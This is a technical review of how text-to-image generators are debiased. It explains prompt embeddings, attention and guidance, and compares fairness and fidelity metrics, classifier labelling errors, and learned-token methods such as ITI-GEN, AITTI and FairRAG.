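# Debiasing and Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Generators: Learned Embeddings Compared with Fine-Tuning

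## How a prompt becomes an image, and how bias and fidelity are measured

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some generators, including Stability AI's Stable Diffusion models and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev. Others, such as OpenAI's GPT Image models and Google's Gemini image models, run only on their owners' servers. All of these generators learned from very large collections of captioned pictures, and their output repeats patterns from those collections that the user didn't ask for. Given "a photo of a nurse", most of them draw a woman almost every time.

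Debiasing means bringing the proportions of groups in the generated images closer to a chosen target, usually equal shares. Some methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and alter only the prompt's embedding, its numerical form, before generation starts. Others use fine-tuning, which continues training to change the weights of the generator or of the network that encodes the prompt. Both approaches are also used for concept erasure, which aims to stop an object, an artistic style or unsafe content from influencing the image. Comparing them requires knowing which part of the image generation process each one changes and how reliable the metrics used to evaluate the results are.

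### From words to picture

A tokeniser splits a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and adds start and end markers. A lookup table then maps each token to a vector called its token embedding, which has 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion v1.4. At this stage, the vector for "doctor" is the same in every prompt.

Next, the text encoder mixes information between the tokens, so that the vector at the position of "doctor" also depends on its neighbours. The encoder is often CLIP, OpenAI's pair of networks trained to place pictures and matching captions close together in one space, or T5, a language model from Google. The generator works from the encoder's output, called the prompt embedding. This embedding can be token-level, with one vector per token, or pooled, with a single vector for the whole prompt. CLIP takes the pooled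 vector from the position of the end marker, while *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the mean of the token vectors.

Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses only the token-level embedding, while FLUX.1-dev uses both a pooled vector from CLIP and a token-level sequence from T5. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) change only the pooled vector in FLUX because they reason that it carries global properties of the image, including demographic ones, while the T5 sequence governs the finer wording.

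The image starts as random noise. At each of a few dozen steps (26 in Sambandham and Schön's runs), a network receives the noisy image, the step number and the prompt embedding, and predicts which part of the image is noise. The program then subtracts some of that noise. Both Stable Diffusion and FLUX do this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end.

The words reach the picture through attention. In cross-attention, each location i of the image computes a query vector qᵢ, and each token j supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The weight of token j at location i grows with the match between query and key:

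wᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The location then receives the weighted sum of the values. A region where a face is forming can thus draw heavily on the token "doctor", and a region of wall hardly at all. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX merge this into one joint operation in which text tokens and image patches all attend to each other. The pooled vector takes a different route: it rescales the signals inside the layers, and does so for the whole image at once.

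The prompt does not specify the doctor's sex, but the image has to show a particular person. Each new sample of noise produces a different person, and the share of men over many samples depends on both the prompt embedding and the model's weights. Changing either one can therefore shift that share.

The simplest intervention is a hard prompt, which names the wanted group in words, such as "a photo of a female doctor". Just after the lookup table, a method can insert learned tokens, which are vectors found by optimisation that act as words in the prompt. *ITI-GEN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) appends such tokens to the user's prompt. After the text encoder, a method can add a demographic direction, a vector that points towards one group, to the prompt embedding, or it can apply a projection, which removes the part of the embedding that lies along chosen directions. A vector added at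 this stage does not mix with the rest of the prompt in the encoder, as a learned token does. Fine-tuning instead changes the weights of the encoder, the attention layers or the whole denoising network.

### Guidance and negative prompts

One more place to step in is the denoising loop. Most generators use classifier-free guidance, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Let f(x, t, c) be the network's output for noisy image x at step t under prompt embedding c. The program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

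f(x, t, ∅) + λ · [f(x, t, c) − f(x, t, ∅)]

The guidance scale λ is often around 7. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt, so each step moves the image away from what the negative prompt describes.

Negative prompts are useful because generators handle negation in ordinary prompts badly. Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"*, point out that "a headshot of a person without glasses" makes glasses more likely. When they used hard prompts to get half the people with glasses and half without, an automatic count gave the equivalent of a 91 to 9 split. With "eyeglasses" as a negative prompt, the split was exactly even. But negative prompting failed for the attribute "no beard", whose name is already a negation, and the same count put every image in the same category.

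*Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) found that applying a negative prompt in the earliest steps can distort the structure of the image, and recommends introducing it midway. Generators that produce an image in a single step cannot use ordinary guidance without visible artefacts, so they need a separate mechanism for negative prompts, such as the one in *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts* (2024).

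### How lopsided the output is

Sambandham and Schön generated 100 portraits of nurses with an unmodified FLUX.1-dev and measured their gender entropy, a balance score that runs from 0 (one group only) to 1 (equal shares). The score was 0.00, as it was for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) labelled 15,000 images of hospital staff from six open models by hand and found no male nurse in any of them.

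The gender balance for some jobs varies more between models. In the same hand-labelled set, surgeons were men in 100% of Qwen-Image's pictures but only 23% of FLUX.1-dev's. Small changes in wording also had large effects. FLUX's surgeons were men in 5% of pictures when the prompt asked for a "beautiful portrait" and in 67% when it asked for a "corporate portrait".

The commercial systems also have strong defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 1,600 images with each of two systems, using four bare prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Gemini Flash 2.5 Image returned 93.7% women and GPT Image 1.5 returned 70.6% men, and an automatic classifier labelled about 96% of the people from both as white. GPT's male majority depended on the wording of the prompt, with 99.2% men for "a human being" but 27.5% for "someone". The language of the prompt can matter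 too. In *BAFIS* (2026), an audit of occupations in English and German, FLUX.1-dev favoured women in one language and came close to balance in the other.

So the measured bias depends on both the model and the prompts. FLUX has no single bias score, and a debiasing result on one prompt template may not carry over to another.

### Scores for balance

Suppose a generator draws 100 doctors, 90 men and 10 women, and the target is equal shares. The measured shares are p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, and the number of groups is k = 2. Five scores are in common use.

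The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from equal shares is Σ pᵢ ln(k·pᵢ). Here that is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It is zero for equal shares and at most ln k, which is 0.69 for two groups. Both Zhang and colleagues and the reproduction of their work report this divergence.

Fairness discrepancy is usually the straight-line distance between the measured shares and the target shares. If two shares each differ from their targets by 0.4, the discrepancy is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. Researchers often compute it from the classifier's average probabilities instead of from counts.

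The gap between groups is |men − women| / (men + women), which is 0.80 here. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, compute this gap for each prompt and then average over prompts. If they averaged before taking the absolute value, an all-male "CEO" and an all-female "nurse" would cancel out and the model would look fair. With images labelled by hand, Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.752 over 100 prompts.

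Fu and colleagues use a normalised deviation, which they credit to *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021):

1 − Σ|pᵢ − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

With two groups, the score is one minus the gap, so the 90 men and 10 women give 1 − 0.8/1 = 0.20. Higher is better. In their tests, unmodified Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.167 on gender, slightly worse than the worked example, and 0.193 on race.

Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, comes to about 0.47 bits. Sambandham and Schön set the base of the logarithm to the number of groups, so equal shares always score 1. For a fixed number of groups, k, entropy and KL divergence give the same information, because in the same units they add up to log k.

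| Men / women | KL (nats) | Fairness discrepancy | Gap | Normalised score | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores rank the rows in the same order but differ widely in value. A set of images with three men for every woman scores 0.81 by entropy and 0.50 by normalised deviation, so the same images can make bias look nearly solved in one paper and half solved in another. KL values also cannot be compared across different numbers of groups, because the maximum is 0.69 for two groups, 1.39 for four and 2.77 for the sixteen combinations of four yes-or-no attributes.

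Sample size also affects these scores. With 100 images, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 9.8 percentage points either way. Small batches can also make a fair generator look unfair by chance. Fu and colleagues generate 12 images per prompt. A generator that chose men and women at random with equal probability would get an average normalised score of about 0.77 over sets of 12, because most sets would not split six and six. For Lyu and colleagues' sets of 20, the same generator would produce an average gap of about 0.18. A method that deliberately alternates the groups can score better than random choice, which matters when comparing a paper that samples the group at random with one that assigns it in equal numbers.

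### Scores for fidelity

A generator could reach perfect balance by ignoring the prompt and drawing random people. Researchers therefore also measure fidelity, which covers how well the image matches the prompt, how good it looks, and how much of the original image the intervention preserves.

CLIP similarity is the usual measure of how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP encodes the prompt and the image as vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Fu and colleagues multiply it by 2.5 because raw values mostly fall between 0 and 0.4. Their unmodified Stable Diffusion 3 scores 0.785 on that scale. Sambandham and Schön object that the measure is circular when CLIP also encodes the prompt for the generator, because the same network then helps both to produce the image and to score it.

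Their alternative is a question-answering score. They ask three separate vision-language models "Is the person in this image a nurse?", changing the profession as needed, and average the probability of the answer "yes". None of the three shares CLIP's text encoder. Even unmodified FLUX scores only 0.57 for nurses and 0.64 for mechanics, so the change from that baseline is more informative than the raw score. They checked the score on only one profession, carpenter, with three sets of 30 images.

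Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a whole batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector; one then computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each batch, and the distance

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. The score depends on the number of images and on which real images are used. It also improves with variety, so balancing the groups can lower FID without making any single picture better.

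FID rankings can differ from human preferences. Gallo Fernández and colleagues measured an FID of 54.86 for ITI-GEN and 65.08 for hard prompts with negative prompting, where lower is better. But when people compared pairs of images side by side, they preferred the hard prompts with negative prompting in 56.58% of cases. When the alternative was plain hard prompts, the vote was nearly even, at 52.24% to 47.76%. Gallo Fernández and colleagues suspect that the real faces used to compute FID resemble the faces from which ITI-GEN learned its tokens. If so, part of ITI-GEN's FID advantage comes from the choice of dataset.

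MUSIQ, a network trained on human ratings, scores the visual quality of a single image without a reference image. It does not use the prompt, so a sharp, well-lit picture of the wrong profession can get a high score.

Researchers measure how much of the original image remains by generating two images from the same starting noise, with and without the intervention, and comparing them. DreamSim is a similarity measure tuned to human judgements of which images look alike. DINO similarity is the cosine between the features that DINO, a vision network trained without labels, extracts from each image. Neither score should reach its maximum in debiasing, because turning a male doctor into a female one changes the image. A high score mostly indicates that the pose, clothes and room stayed the same.

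Some papers combine all their metrics into one average, which obscures the results more than it clarifies them. Fu and colleagues rank methods by the mean of fairness, CLIP similarity and MUSIQ. In their gender test, fairness ranges from 0.167 to 0.732 across methods, while CLIP similarity ranges only from 0.755 to 0.809, so the average mostly repeats the fairness ranking.

### When the count itself is wrong

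Every balance score starts from a count of men and women, or of light and dark skin, and a classifier usually does the counting when there are thousands of images. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a woman". FairFace and DeepFace are dedicated face classifiers.

In the reproduction of ITI-GEN by Gallo Fernández and colleagues, CLIP's labelling errors badly distorted the measured bias. For the attribute "mustache", CLIP's labels gave a KL divergence of 0.28, equivalent to a split of about 86 to 14, but labelling the images by hand gave 0.00, a perfect balance. For "heavy makeup", CLIP's errors made the method look less biased than it was, with a divergence of 0.05 by CLIP and 0.11 by hand.

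High average accuracy does not rule this out, because what matters is the accuracy on each group. If the true share of men is p, and a classifier is right about men with probability a and about women with probability b, the measured share of men is

p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) found that two classifiers with very similar average accuracy produced errors of 6.84% and 11.98% in the measured share, because the second made more of its mistakes on the larger group.

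DeepFace can be far more accurate on men than on women. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, generated faces with the sex stated in the prompt and then ran gender classifiers on them. On plain faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace recognised 99.6% of the men and 51.1% of the women. With those rates, the formula gives a measured share of 74% male for a balanced set and 49% male for a set with no men.

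That bears on one of the largest recent audits, *Newer Is Not Fairer*. Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, used DeepFace to classify gender, and found 76.4% men. They argue that classifier error could explain this result only if it were one-sided and implausibly large. Doh and colleagues found an error of about that size for Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the four generations. But either Gupta or Brown also checked 50 of the images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. That much agreement would be unlikely if the error were so large across the whole set, so the male majority is probably real.

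The figures for individual jobs are much less reliable. Gupta and Brown report that 40% of the nurses generated by Stable Diffusion XL are male, but Vandewiele and colleagues counted by hand for the same model and found none. The prompts differ, and Gupta and Brown's include workplace scenes, but the gap could also arise if DeepFace, the classifier they use, mistakes many women for men. Fu and colleagues also count with DeepFace, so their fairness scores may be wrong for the same reason.

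FairFace does better in most tests, though its accuracy depends on the pictures. It recognised 96.8% of the women in Doh and colleagues' Stable Diffusion 2.1 set and classified gender correctly in all of Sambandham and Schön's clean FLUX portraits. On Lyu and colleagues' more varied images, its accuracy was 88% for women and 99% for men. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that FairFace was 99.7% accurate on gender and 95.7% on race, compared with 92.7% and 87.7% for DeepFace. FairFace is less accurate on age, and *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports 73% for age on real photographs, compared with 97% for gender and 90% for race.

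Lyu and colleagues labelled 6,000 images by hand and could not assign a gender to 12.48% of them, because they showed several people, no one, or a person from behind. CLIP on its own assigns these images a gender anyway. A variant that discards doubtful cases also discarded about four in five of the clear images, and it overestimated one generator's bias by 26.95%. Lyu and colleagues came within 1.23% of the hand-labelled scores by first detecting faces, then dropping images with more than one prominent person, and then applying CLIP.

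Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. MiVOLO, another of the seven classifiers in that comparison, came within 1% of the true score for Stable Diffusion XL overall, but its scores for individual prompts were off by an average of 0.158 on a scale from −1 (all women) to +1 (all men).

The danger is greater when a method optimises the same classifier that is later used to evaluate it, because the generator may learn to produce whatever that classifier scores well. Such a method should at least be evaluated with other models too. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses CLIP's labels as the training reward, so it repeats the evaluation with FairFace and a vision-language model.

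### What the labels leave out

Almost all of these tools classify people as men or women by appearance, the only evidence available in a generated image. They have no category for anyone who fits neither label, so they leave non-binary people out of the count. This can also make bias scores misleading. An intervention that removes gender cues from the prompt embedding may produce androgynous faces. A two-way classifier must label each one male or female, and if it splits them about evenly, the set scores the same as a balanced set of men and women.

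Race labels are coarser still. Sambandham and Schön found that FairFace often misclassified Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian, so they dropped both groups from their evaluation. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* leaves them out of its classifier check for a similar reason. Dropping these groups makes the remaining counts more reliable, but it also means that a generator that never draws a Middle Eastern person can get a perfect score. The remaining categories can hide similar omissions. Doh and colleagues saw only Northeast Asian features in the faces Stable Diffusion produced for "Asian".

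Zhang and colleagues measure skin tone instead of race because, they argue, tone can be read from pixels while race is a social category. Tone also captures differences that race labels miss. In Balestri's audit, the classifier labeled about 96% of the people drawn by each commercial model as white, but those drawn by Gemini were noticeably darker on the ten-step Monk scale. However, lighting and make-up also affect measured tone. Gemini drew mostly women, often with blush on their cheeks, and Balestri thinks this explains part of the difference.

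Scoring each attribute separately can miss a skew in how attributes combine. For example, a set of images showing 50 white women and 50 Black men is balanced by gender, and by race if those are the only two racial groups counted, but it includes no Black women. Detecting this requires counting each combination of attributes, which takes more images because each added attribute multiplies the number of groups.

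## Learning a token for each demographic group from example images

Hard prompts can balance a generator's output if a program names each group equally often. In Zhang and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, this almost eliminated the imbalance between the sexes, reducing the KL divergence from equal shares from 0.343 to 0.00001. For young and old people, the divergence fell from 0.578 to 0.027. The main reason to use learned tokens instead is to handle attributes that are hard to describe in words.

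### Where naming the group fails

Many attributes have no ordinary name for their absence. Zhang and colleagues wrote hard prompts for the 40 yes-or-no attributes in CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs. Eight of these attributes have a plain name for both sides, such as "young" and "old", and their KL divergence with hard prompts averages 0.03. The other 32 rely on "no" or "without" and average 0.21. Neckties had the highest divergence, 0.69, which means that every image was in the same category. CLIP labelled the generated images and may be less accurate on negated attributes, so labelling errors could explain part of the gap.

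For eyeglasses, hard prompts most likely replaced a shortage of glasses with a surplus. Unmodified Stable Diffusion drew about 92% of people without glasses, but the words "without eyeglasses" tend to produce glasses. If every "with eyeglasses" prompt worked and only one in five of the "without eyeglasses" prompts did, about 90% of people would have glasses. The KL divergence would not reveal this reversal, because it is the same whichever group is larger. It is 0.375 with no intervention and 0.371 with hard prompts.

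Newer generators still have this problem. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge images that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image made from prompts that ruled something out, such as "a desk without a lamp". The unwanted thing was still visible in 87.3% of the images. On an automatic score with a maximum of 1, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did better than open models given the same prompts, but still scored low, at about 0.09 against 0.03.

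Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, tested eleven models on positive and negated versions of the same request. Accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". Giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder trained to handle negation raised its overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%, so a better encoder alone does not seem to solve the problem. Both benchmarks mostly test objects, but "a person without eyeglasses" has the same grammatical form.

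Skin tone is hard to name because everyday language has no agreed words for the six or ten steps of a skin tone scale, although "pale skin" and "dark skin" work well as a pair, with a divergence of 0.0028 in Zhang and colleagues' test. Generators also miss some of the tones that do have names. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev on 200 images per tone and found that all three produced skin tones that did not match the prompt. SDXL did poorly on dark skin and often drew light skin too dark. *DebiasPI* (2025), which rewrites prompts for OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in repeated rounds, could not obtain the four palest Monk shades even with a target heavily skewed towards light skin. When it listed races instead of skin tones, the images showed only medium brown skin.

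In *FairRAG*, Shrestha, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of naming sex and naming skin tone in one experiment. They added sentences such as "This person is 55-year old, dark-skinned, female" to prompts for 80 professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1. On an entropy score from 0 to 1, gender balance rose from 0.273 to 0.766, while skin tone balance rose only from 0.224 to 0.334. The prompts used three names for skin tone but the score used the ten Monk shades, so much of the scale could have been empty even if every image had matched its prompt.

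A general request for variety is even less reliable. In 2022, Hritik Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a phrase such as "if all individuals can be a lawyer irrespective of their gender" to the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this lowered the divergence for sex from 0.343 to 0.143 but raised it for skin tone (pale or dark) from 0.308 to 0.644. Shrestha and colleagues found that similar wording often made the generator draw a grid of small pictures.

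### One learned word for every prompt

Textual inversion, which Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns a token that reproduces the subject of a few example pictures. Kim, Kim and colleagues applied the idea to bias in *De-stereotyping Text-to-image Models through Prompt Tuning* (2023). They trained a single token, V\*, so that a frozen generator given "V\* a photo of a doctor" would produce a balanced mix of men and women.

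There was little evidence that the token worked across occupations. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), who trained their own five-token prefix in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, point out that Kim and colleagues trained the token on one occupation and tested it on two others. Hou, Li and Loy (2024) report in *AITTI* that Kim and colleagues themselves found the token carried over only to occupations with the same majority group as the training occupation. We would expect this if the token simply pushed images towards women, which would reduce the bias for "doctor" but increase it for "nurse".

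### How ITI-GEN learns its tokens

In ITI-GEN, Zhang and colleagues give every group its own tokens and define the group with pictures instead of words. Training uses about 25 reference images for each category of an attribute, such as "with eyeglasses" and "without eyeglasses". Pictures of faces without glasses are as easy to supply as pictures of faces with them, so the method doesn't need to express "without" in words. For skin tone, they used computer-generated faces with known skin colour, sorted into six types. Each image needs a label only for the attribute being learned, so a set for skin tone and a separate set for age are enough to learn both.

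The method then creates three learned tokens per category, each a vector of 768 numbers that starts at zero, and places them after the words of the prompt. If T is the sequence of token embeddings for "a headshot of a person" and Sᵢ the three tokens for category i, the new prompt is

Pᵢ = [T; Sᵢ]

CLIP then encodes the prompt and each reference image as vectors in its shared space. The obvious training goal would be to bring the prompt close to the pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that this pulls in everything the pictures show, not only the attribute, and degrades the generated images. They therefore compare differences between categories. Let Δ_I be the average image vector of category i minus that of category j, and Δ_P the same difference between the two prompt vectors. The direction alignment loss is

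L_dir = 1 − cos(Δ_I, Δ_P)

Anything that both sets of pictures have in common, such as the framing of a headshot, cancels in the subtraction.

In a two-dimensional example, the pictures with glasses differ from those without by (0.2, −0.2), and the two prompts differ by (0.3, −0.1). The dot product is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08. The lengths are 0.283 and 0.316, so the cosine is 0.08 / 0.0894 = 0.89 and the loss is 1 − 0.89 = 0.11. Training adjusts the tokens to turn the prompt direction towards (1, −1), where the loss would be zero.

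The loss depends only on the direction. A prompt difference of (0.03, −0.01), ten times shorter, would also give 0.11, and so would one ten times longer. With this loss alone, the tokens can drift until the prompt no longer resembles a description of a person. The semantic consistency loss limits that drift:

L_sem = max(0, 0.8 − cos(E(P), E(T)))

where E is CLIP's text encoder. An extended prompt with a cosine of 0.85 to the original incurs no penalty, while one at 0.70 incurs 0.10. The threshold corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Zhang and colleagues chose it because ordinary hard prompts for the 40 CelebA attributes have an average similarity of 0.8 to the neutral prompt, so the tokens can move the prompt about as far as a typical attribute name would.

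The total loss sums both terms over every pair of categories, so eyeglasses have one pair and six skin tones have fifteen. Training changes only the tokens. CLIP supplies the whole training signal, so the image generator does not run, and training for a single attribute takes about five minutes on one graphics card. The same tokens can then be added to the end of other prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained them on "a headshot of a person" and show images in which the tokens also diversify lawyers and pilots. A generator with a different text encoder would need new tokens, because the vectors are meaningful only to the encoder used in training.

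### Several attributes at once

To draw a woman with dark skin, ITI-GEN adds the three tokens for "woman" to the three for "dark skin", position by position, and appends the three sums to the prompt. The prompt therefore grows by three tokens however many attributes are combined. Zhang and colleagues also tried placing the sets one after another, but this lowered image quality and sometimes lost an attribute. They chose three tokens because fewer captured the attributes poorly and more made the images worse.

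Summing also keeps the number of trained values small. Four yes-or-no attributes have eight categories, so training has to find 8 × 3 × 768 = 18,432 numbers to cover all 16 combinations. Separate tokens for each combination would take twice as many. The difference grows when attributes have more categories. Two sexes, six skin tones and nine age groups make 108 combinations but only 17 categories, which take 39,168 numbers instead of 248,832.

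This sum combines the learned tokens before the text encoder, whereas a demographic direction is added after the encoder and doesn't lengthen the prompt. Each appended token has its own position, and in CLIP's text encoder a position draws only on itself and the positions before it. ITI-GEN's tokens are therefore influenced by the word "doctor" but don't change the vector at "doctor". They affect the image through their own positions and later ones, including the end marker. V\*, which is placed at the front of the prompt, changes the vector of every word after it.

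### Why the groups come out equal

Nothing in ITI-GEN's training refers to proportions. The balance comes from the choice of prompt at generation time: a program picks each combination of tokens equally often. Suppose the tokens for men produce a man with probability a, and the tokens for women produce a woman with probability b. If each set supplies half the prompts, the share of men is

½a + ½(1 − b)

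If the tokens for men and women always work and each group's tokens are used in half the prompts, exactly half the images show men, however skewed the original generator was. If the tokens for men always work but those for women work 80% of the time, 60% of the images show men, a KL divergence of 0.02 from an even split. Other proportions need no new training. With reliable tokens, the program can produce 30% women by using the tokens for women in 30% of the prompts.

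The share is one half whenever a and b are equal, even if both are low, so a good balance score does not prove that each token produces its group. Showing that requires a separate count for each token.

### The original results

Zhang and colleagues tested single attributes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five prompts ("a headshot of a person", and the same for a professor, doctor, worker and firefighter). They generated 200 images per prompt for each attribute, and CLIP labelled most of the images. The table gives the KL divergence from equal shares, first for single attributes and then for combinations.

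| Attribute | Unmodified | Hard prompts | ITI-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.343 | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |
| Young or old | 0.578 | 0.027 | 0.0002 |
| Pale or dark skin | 0.308 | 0.0028 | 0 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.375 | 0.371 | 0.0002 |
| Mustache | 0.111 | 0.241 | 0.0005 |
| Sex and age | 0.882 | 0.0035 | 0.0001 |
| Sex, age and eyeglasses | 1.187 | 0.399 | 0.061 |
| Sex, age, eyeglasses and smile | 1.406 | 0.476 | 0.094 |

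For sex and skin tone in two categories, ITI-GEN's lead over hard prompts is too small to matter. Its large gains are for eyeglasses, mustaches, and combinations that include eyeglasses. When attributes vary independently, the divergence for a combination equals the sum of their separate divergences. For hard prompts, eyeglasses alone contribute 0.371 of the 0.399 in the three-attribute test. ITI-GEN's separate divergences for the same three attributes sum to 0.0004, but its joint divergence is 0.061. Most of its remaining error therefore comes from combining the attributes. Either the summed tokens work less reliably, or some attributes still tend to appear together.

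The results were less one-sided in the wider test, which covered all 40 CelebA attributes with the single prompt "a headshot of a person". Hard prompts did better on five attributes, including rosy cheeks, high cheekbones and necklaces. For necklaces, ITI-GEN had a divergence of 0.495, against 0.059 for hard prompts. ITI-GEN also produced few men with heavy make-up, a combination that is rare in the photographs used to train such generators. Zhang and colleagues still use words for some attributes. One of their examples uses the prompt "a headshot of a young man" and adds learned tokens only for the mustache.

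CLIP supplied the training signal, and most of the counts also relied on its labels, so the near-zero values are less impressive than they look. But training never used generated images, so it could not directly exploit CLIP's errors in labelling them.

The consistency loss greatly improved image quality. With tokens learned from CelebA, FID (lower is better) was 60.38 with the loss and 77.78 without it, compared with 67.40 for unmodified Stable Diffusion. The same pattern held for two other sources of reference images. The computer-generated faces gave the best score, 51.83, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the clean backgrounds in those images. Part of the improvement over the unmodified generator may simply reflect more varied faces.

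The method worked even with poor reference sets. It still balanced men and women when one sex outnumbered the other in the set, when the images were blurred, and when all the pictures of a category showed the same person. Later tests, including the reproduction by Gallo Fernández and colleagues and *FairQueue* (2024), found more serious problems, with damaged images and tokens that changed the wrong attribute.

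### A token that adapts to the occupation

ITI-GEN's tokens always specify which group to draw. Hou and colleagues wanted a token that, like V\*, specifies no group and leaves the outcome to the random noise, but that also works for both doctors and nurses. They began by training one fixed token for gender with textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On five unseen occupations where women dominate, it lowered the KL divergence from 0.440 to 0.272. It helped less on five where men dominate, lowering the divergence from 0.517 to 0.415. Hou and colleagues conclude that the token had just learned to produce more men. That can't be the whole explanation, because a token that only produced more men would have raised the divergence for the male-dominated occupations.

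AITTI computes a different token for each occupation. A small network with four transformer blocks takes a general gender token and the occupation's token embedding, and outputs one adjusted token. The prompt becomes "a photo of a ⟨token⟩ firefighter". The method assumes that the embedding of "firefighter" already contains information about which gender the generator tends to depict.

For training data, they had Stable Diffusion generate 20 images for each sex in each of 24 occupations, 960 in all. The loss has two parts. One is the ordinary denoising loss, the error in predicting the noise added to a training image. The other, the anchor loss, compares the noise prediction under the neutral learned token with the prediction under a hard prompt that names the group in the image:

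L_anchor = average of ‖f(x, t, c_token) − f(x, t, c_named)‖²

The symbols f, x and t mean the same as in the guidance formula. If the training image shows a woman, c_named is the embedding of "a photo of a female firefighter".

One token can match two opposite targets because the prediction also depends on the noisy image. When the image is almost pure noise, it doesn't show whether the person is a man or a woman, so the squared error is smallest when the prediction lies midway between the two targets. That is also the right prediction for a generator that should produce men and women equally often. Once a face starts to form, the image shows which target applies, and the prediction can move toward that target.

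AITTI reduced gender bias substantially compared with no intervention, but less than ITI-GEN did. Hou and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 24 new occupations and used CLIP to label them. AITTI lowered the gender divergence from 0.358 to 0.130, equivalent to moving from about a 90/10 split to about 75/25. ITI-GEN, which alternated its tokens in equal numbers, reached 0.008, or roughly 56/44. On age, AITTI lowered the divergence only from 0.232 to 0.217, while ITI-GEN reached 0.156. The two were nearly level on race, at 0.363 for AITTI and 0.370 for ITI-GEN, but that comparison is unfair to ITI-GEN because its tokens were learned from skin tone images rather than racial categories.

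AITTI kept slightly more of the prompt's meaning than ITI-GEN in that test. Its CLIP similarity for gender was 0.279, while ITI-GEN scored 0.275 and the unmodified generator scored 0.282. These differences are small compared with the gap in balance.

Most of AITTI's gain on gender came from the anchor loss. A fixed token trained with that loss reached a divergence of 0.182, and the adaptive network lowered it to 0.130. Without the anchor loss, the network's divergence was 0.398, higher than the unmodified generator's. The method was also less effective outside the main test. With "reading a book" added to the prompt, the divergence was 0.267, and on Stable Diffusion 2.1 the method only lowered it from 0.417 to 0.307. Hou and colleagues suggest that combining tokens for several attributes may even help, but the race divergence rose from 0.314 with the race and gender tokens to 0.593 when the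 age token was added, almost the level of the unmodified generator.

### A token made from a retrieved photograph

FairRAG makes a new token for every image. Shrestha and colleagues collected about 330,000 photographs of people, and for each prompt the program retrieves suitable ones and uses one photograph per generated image. CLIP's image encoder turns the photograph into a vector v, and a single trained matrix H converts it into a token that the generator can use. The finished sequence is

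c′ = (w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, H(v))

where w₁ to wₙ are the vectors that the text encoder has produced for the prompt. Unlike ITI-GEN's tokens, H(v) bypasses the text encoder. It still has its own position, so the image can attend to it separately from the words.

Shrestha and colleagues kept the generator frozen and trained H on another 173,000 photographs, all paired with the prompt "Photo of a person". That prompt doesn't specify age, sex or skin tone, so H has to pass on whatever information helps reconstruct the photograph.

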